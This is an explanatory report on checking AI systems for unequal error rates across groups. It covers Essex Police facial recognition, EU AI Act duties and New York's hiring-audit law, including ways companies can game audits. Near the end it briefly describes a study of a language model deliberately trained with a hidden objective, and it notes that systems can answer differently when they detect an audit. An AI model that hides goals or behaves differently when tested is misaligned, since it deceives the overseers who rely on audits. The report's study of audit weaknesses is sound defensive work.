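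Deployments resumed in April 2026. The software now rejects watchlist pictures with faces less than 100 pixels wide. Corsight says it has also reduced the disparity in who is found, but the force mentions no independent test of the changed algorithm in its account. The vans may therefore be running a version that neither study tested. The new procedure from Essex Police (2026) also lets a senior officer lower the threshold for a deployment if they give their reasons in writing.

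*Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, a Biometric Update article that relies on a company announcement, reports that the first 22 deployments of live facial recognition scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, none of them false. If each face was a different person, the actual false positive rate is probably below 1 in 118,000. For a group that makes up 2% of passers-by, the same result only shows that the rate is below about 1 in 2,400.

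The force now reviews its alerts every quarter by age, gender and ethnicity. These reviews cannot detect the gap that Cambridge found, because a wanted person the software misses never appears in the alerts, and the force does not normally record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists. To measure that gap again, it would have to send known people past the cameras. The ICO says all forces should routinely test for bias. In August 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that, after audits of five forces, checks on accuracy and bias were among the areas needing urgent attention.

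### Duties after release under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the work of monitoring between provider and deployer. Under Article 72, the provider must have a monitoring plan and actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include the rules on bias in Article 10, so a plan that tracked only overall accuracy would be hard to defend. But Article 72 does not mention error rates by group. It also exempts the sensitive operational data of police forces, so the provider of a police system may never see the results it most needs.

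Article 26 requires the deployer to use and monitor the system according to the instructions for use and to pass relevant information to the provider. If the instructions don't cover gender or ethnic groups, the deployer can monitor as required without comparing error rates between them. The deployer must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. A police force that loads thumbnail pictures onto a watchlist would have trouble meeting this duty. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend use.

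Article 27 requires a fundamental rights assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have to do one. The assessment must name the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms they face, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if those harms occur. The deployer must update the assessment when anything it covers changes, which could well include a new camera or threshold.

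Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can qualify. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in most cases no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident.

This deadline suits a sudden failure better than a gap in error rates. A rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection, which doesn't reveal that the tool now rejects qualified women twice as often as it used to. Someone has to compute the rate before anyone becomes aware of an incident, so the reporting duty depends on the quality of the monitoring under Articles 26 and 72.

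### How long a change takes to show

Suppose a benefits office knows from earlier tests that its software wrongly flags 2% of entitled women. After an update, the rate doubles to 4%. Each month the office takes a random sample of claims and establishes the right answer, which gives it 200 entitled women. It wants a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the change. Because it is looking only for an increase, it can use a one-sided test:

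n = [1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96)]² / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 390

The office therefore needs about 390 cases, or two months of data, though the formula is approximate. With 400 cases, the office would expect 8 wrong flags at the old rate and 16 at the new one. Setting the alarm at 14 or more wrong flags keeps the false alarm risk at about 3%, but the chance of noticing the change is then about 73% rather than 80%.

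If the software processes 10,000 entitled women each month, the doubled rate causes 400 extra wrong flags in the two months before the test detects it. For a small ethnic group with 20 relevant cases a month, the same test would take more than a year and a half. If the old rate of 2% is only an estimate from a sample of similar size, the office needs about 900 cases from before the update and 900 from after it.

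Testing every month also raises the chance of a false alarm, to 46% over a year of independent tests at 5% each. A cumulative sum chart handles this better. Each month the office subtracts about 6 from the number of wrong flags and adds the result to a running total, which is never allowed to fall below zero. The 6 is the midpoint between the 4 wrong flags expected at the old rate and the 8 expected at the new one. One bad month adds little to the total, but a lasting increase eventually pushes it past a limit that the office has set in advance.

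The office can notice some warning signs earlier because they don't require knowing the right answers. It can use every claim, instead of just the sample, to compare how often the software flags each group, how the scores are distributed and how many documents are unreadable. A sudden rise in flags on one group after an update is a good reason to check more of them immediately, although it doesn't prove that the flags are wrong.

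### Does human review correct a biased output?

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities.

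In an experiment with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul et al., *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the discriminatory one. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, but participants' own prejudices still influenced them. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

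A hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025), *No Thoughts Just AI*, suggests that biased AI advice can create bias in people's decisions. The 528 participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice or the advice was unbiased. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

Evidence from real work is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores calls about possible child neglect, and staff decide which to investigate. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that following the software alone would have produced a 20% difference between the rates of investigation for Black and white children. The staff's decisions reduced it to 9%. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the same office when a technical fault had made some scores wrong, and found that staff were less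 likely to follow the software's recommendation in those cases. The 2022 study's comparison is of investigation rates, so it does not show that the staff made fewer mistakes about Black children.

The Allegheny staff had information that the software lacked, including what the caller had said, and had experience of the families' circumstances. Participants in an experiment usually see little more than a file and a recommendation. That difference probably explains much of the disagreement, and it suggests that people reviewing face recognition matches are poorly placed to correct errors. An officer comparing two similar faces has hardly any information that the software has not already used. In Essex, officers stopped the wrong person after the alerts of 23 and 26 August 2025, and the force's later review found that the faces did look alike. Police inspectors have since found some officers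 relying too heavily on matches from the national database.

Reviewers also can't correct mistakes they never see. If staff look only at flagged claims or shortlisted applicants, they may remove some false positives, but they won't notice when the software has rejected a qualified woman.

A deployer that relies on human review can test it by recording the software's output and the final decision for each case, then computing both error rates for each group before and after review. It can also give reviewers a random share of cases without the software's recommendation. If their decisions are fairer on those cases than on the rest, the recommendation is influencing the people who are supposed to check it.

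## Whether mandatory checks find disparities in practice

Nobody can yet say whether the EU's AI Act makes providers find gaps in error rates, because its testing duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. The closest evidence comes from New York City, which has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, and from interviews with European developers and users who were waiting for the Act. The New York results are mostly discouraging, but the city's law has weaknesses a better law could avoid.

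### What a New York audit must compute

New York's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The fine can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

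If the tool selects people, the auditor computes the selection rate for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the median score is a poor cut-off because employers set their own. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 150 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

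Neither calculation requires establishing which applicants were qualified, so the audit can't produce error rates. Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaching the law, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers in autumn 2023. They searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for shops or warehouses.

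These numbers are consistent with widespread noncompliance but don't prove it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers can use identical software and only one of them will need an audit. Each employer judges whether its own use meets one of these conditions.

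An employer may therefore have published no audit because it doesn't use such a tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or doesn't know about the law. It may also still be looking for an auditor, have posted the report where the students didn't find it, or be withholding a bad result. An outsider can't tell which of these employers comply with the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

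Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A low impact ratio does not violate Local Law 144, but publishing it gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, which can cost far more than the fine for not publishing. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

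### What the published audits contained

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, the warning threshold under the four-fifths rule. All of these low ratios were for ethnic groups or combinations of ethnicity and sex, and none were for sex alone. Compulsory audits therefore do reveal disparities in selection, and the requirement to test combined groups was useful.

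Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. The two results are closer than they look, because one is a share of audits and the other is a count of individual ratios. The nine low ratios could have come from as many as nine of the 13 distinct reports in the earlier study. But people who work in the audit industry said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. If they are right, employers are probably publishing the better results.

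The published ratios are also less certain than they appear. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown, and in several, far more people were missing than counted. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter for each group:

lowest selection rate = selected / (known members + missing people)

highest selection rate = (selected + missing people) / (known members + missing people)

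Missing demographic data can hide a disparity. If a tool selects 90 of 200 Black applicants, or 45%, and the highest rate for any group is 50%, the impact ratio is 0.9. Now suppose another 100 applicants did not state their ethnicity and all of them were Black. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. If it rejected them all, the selection rate would be 30% and the ratio 0.6. In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this worst-case assumption. The figure fell to 28% under the more realistic assumption that people with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, which still leaves a lot of doubt.

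Auditors often left out small groups, which the law allows for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This mostly affected Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives.

The worst audits did not usefully test the tool. The law allows artificial test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used them. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores are unrelated to ethnicity or sex, so in a large sample they give ratios near 1 however the real tool behaves. Another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

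### The comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper reports that the responsible city agency had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

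Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, one of the main auditors under the law. If all 17 problems were real breaches, the agency caught about 6% of them at best. But nobody has ruled on whether they were, and one company may account for several. The comparison also can't show how many other companies should have published an audit, because all 32 companies it covered had published one.

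The agency relied mainly on complaints, which rarely reached it. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls were misdirected. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The agency argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because rejected applicants rarely know whether software scored them, let alone whether the law covered that software.

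The agency fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including ones to improve its reviews of audits and to check that employers renew them each year. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the violations the comptroller had identified, citing limited resources.

The AI Act also lets companies make the first judgement about whether their system is covered. But under the Act as it stood in 2025, a provider that claimed an exemption for a listed use had to register that decision. Registration would let an authority see who had claimed an exemption, which New York's agency cannot do.

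### What European developers did not know how to test

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) studied what providers and deployers were doing before the AI Act's duties applied. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (FRA, 2025) draws on 38 interviews held in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. Eleven were with providers, 10 with deployers, five with organisations that were both, and 12 with outside experts. The interviews covered systems for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

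The sample is small and does not represent all providers. FRA also had trouble finding people willing to talk, so the organisations that agreed may have been more careful than most. Even so, none of the providers or deployers had a structured way of assessing risks to fundamental rights. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks. They were more aware of discrimination than the people FRA had interviewed for a 2020 report, but usually dealt with it informally.

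Companies in hiring had the most experience of testing for bias, but their tests had limits. One provider wanted to compare ethnic groups, but CVs rarely state ethnicity, so it used nationality instead and admitted that this was not a very good substitute. Such a test puts Black and white Dutch applicants in the same group, so it can't find a gap between them. A deployer had measured bias by gender and age, which raised awareness in the organisation but led to no new measures or policies.

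Several respondents did not know which measure to use. One deployer had chosen a measure that was easy to explain, but said that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories". Public benefits bodies lacked data on sensitive characteristics or did not know how to handle them. The developers of an asylum system could not check whether it relied on proxies for protected characteristics, because they could not access the necessary data.

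Interviewees also gave conflicting accounts of a system that assesses prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending. Its deployer said two audits had found no bias related to the variables the system uses. An outside expert said the system seemed to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk levels. Both could be right, since an audit limited to the system's own variables would miss a gap between ethnic groups if ethnicity was not one of them. Higher risk levels are a good reason to check whether the system makes more mistakes about Roma prisoners, but they don't prove that it does.

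FRA concluded that self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough money and expertise. Lack of knowledge is part of the problem, and more guidance should help. Buscemi and colleagues found few concrete methods for turning the Act's requirements into checks, and proposed a list of their own. But guidance won't help if a company has no reason to follow it. One provider told FRA that it had not developed internal guidelines because customers had not shown enough interest in fundamental rights.

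### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor can see

A provider that assesses itself knows the system and has all the data, but it also wants the system to pass. An outside auditor has less reason to want this. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), New York's rules bar auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in a company that did. But the client still chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who reports an unwelcome result may lose next year's work. Gerchick and colleagues came across one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. That could mean the auditor was lenient, or that clients didn't publish the failures.

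An experiment in pollution control shows how much the way auditors are paid can matter. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen set of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Measuring emissions is simpler than measuring error rates, but the conflict of interest is the same, and an AI law could use the same remedies.

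Even an honest auditor depends on what the client provides. *Access Denied* (2025) distinguishes three levels of access, which differ in what an auditor can check:

| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Totals of right and wrong decisions for each group | Compute error rates for those groups | The client may have left out cases, and the auditor can't examine other groups |
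| A record for each person, with the system's output, the right answer and the group | Recalculate the rates and compare other groups | The client may have chosen which people to include |
| Records with right answers and groups, but no access to the system or its outputs | Examine the data | The auditor can't compute the system's error rates |

Local Law 144 does not specify what access an auditor must have. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, found that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Auditors said they had difficulty getting the data they needed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the law also leaves open whether an audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. An audit of the software alone would miss a gap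 that arises when recruiters overrule the software's recommendations for women more often than for men.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws give auditors more access. For example, a company could let auditors run any test they like on a system remotely, including with their own test cases. The company could keep the system's internal workings hidden to protect its trade secrets.

### Choosing data that pass

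A company can get a good result without falsifying anything, because New York allows an auditor to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women at one employer, an impact ratio of 0.5. At each of nine other employers, it selects 200 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. The combined selection rates are 20% for men and 19% for women, a ratio of 0.95. The first employer can publish this figure, and an applicant has no way to work out that employer's own ratio. In the audits they reviewed, Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report. They also found what appeared to be the same results in reports from different companies.

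A provider can also choose a favourable test period. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 10% of qualified men and 17% of qualified women, and the pass mark allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points. With 100 qualified people of each gender a month, the measured gap has about a one-in-three chance of falling within the limit in any single month, and about a 99% chance of doing so in at least one month of a year. If the auditor pools all 12 months, the chance falls to about 7%. The test period, like the measure and the pass mark, should therefore be fixed before anyone sees the results.

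A more determined company could choose which individual cases to disclose. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2020) presents an algorithm that picks a subset of a company's real decisions in which selection rates look equal, but which otherwise resembles the full data as closely as possible. The paper shows, in theory and in experiments, that an outsider would find it difficult to detect the selection, even by comparing the published subset with other data. An auditor can avoid this problem by drawing the sample from the company's full records, provided those records are complete.

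If the auditor queries the system directly, the company could falsify the answers. A simple case shows why the method from Ajarra and Basu needs the probability of a false answer to be below one half. If a company reverses each yes-or-no answer at random with probability p, then

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2p)

If 40% of answers are reversed, a 20-point gap in selection rates shrinks to 4 points. An auditor who knew the share reversed could correct for this, but would need about 25 times as many answers for the same precision. At 50%, the gap disappears, and no number of queries will recover it.

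A company that can recognise an auditor's queries could answer them with a different, fairer model. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. An auditor can likewise rerun real cases from an AI system's logs and compare the answers with the original decisions. This is another reason for logs to record the input, the model version and the threshold.

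### Evidence in favour of mandatory checks

Public testing can change what companies sell. After Gender Shades, all three vendors it tested released versions with much lower error rates for darker-skinned women. That test was not mandatory, and the researchers chose the test data and measure themselves and named the companies in the published results. A mandatory audit may have much less effect if the company being audited controls the data, the measure and what is published.

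British policing offers some evidence that a legal duty can lead to useful tests. Police forces must consider discrimination under the public sector equality duty, and tests commissioned by the Home Office and Essex Police revealed gaps, though they may have commissioned them anyway. Finding a gap also doesn't guarantee a remedy, as the police chiefs' return to a lower threshold shows.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that New York's law led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Avoiding the tools reduces the number of people they can harm, but applicants may be no better off if the recruiters who replace the software are also biased. It is much less clear whether employers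 have used audit results to switch to a fairer supplier. Combined data and missing demographic information would make that comparison difficult.

Some providers want the rules. One developer of educational software told FRA that the AI Act was an opportunity for everyone in the field to do the work properly. Others expected the Act to create fairer competition. A company that pays for careful testing is at a disadvantage if its rivals can skip it, and making testing mandatory removes that disadvantage if authorities enforce the requirement.

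### How to measure a detection rate

This evidence doesn't show how often a mandatory check would catch a real gap in error rates. Counting the gaps that audits report isn't enough, because nobody knows how many the audits missed. To measure the detection rate, researchers would need to test the checks on systems whose gaps they already know.

Researchers could build, say, 60 hiring or credit systems and give half of them a gap in error rates between groups. The gaps would vary in size, cause and the group affected, and some would appear only for a combined group such as Black women. Independent auditors would then test the systems without knowing which had gaps, with the time, money and access they would have in a real audit. The detection rate is the share of systems with gaps that the auditors catch. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, since an auditor who flagged every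 system would have a perfect detection rate.

Testing auditors on thirty systems with gaps would give only a rough estimate of their detection rate. If they caught 24, the estimate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90%. To compare self-assessment with outside audit, the researchers would have to give the same systems to company staff and outside auditors, and give the staff a realistic incentive to pass them.

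Recording where each failed audit went wrong would also help. Suppose 60% of auditors test Black women as a separate group, 80% of those have enough data to detect the gap, and 90% of those who detect it report it. Then only 43% of auditors (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9) would report the gap. Requiring auditors to test combinations of gender and ethnicity would then raise that share more than a larger test set would.

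Other fields already do something similar. Medical laboratories regularly receive samples for which the organiser knows the right result. In AI safety, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model was deliberately trained with a hidden flaw and four teams were asked to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but not see its internal workings or training data, did not. Four teams and one model are too few to give a detection rate, but the result supports the auditors who ask for more access.

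Nobody seems to have run a trial like this on audits for unequal error rates. The New York comptroller's review comes closest, because two sets of officials examined the same 32 companies. But it compared how well they spotted breaches of the audit rules, and neither side knew in advance which tools were biased. The EU could fund a proper trial before December 2027, giving auditors the draft standards as instructions, and correct the weak steps before providers have to rely on them.
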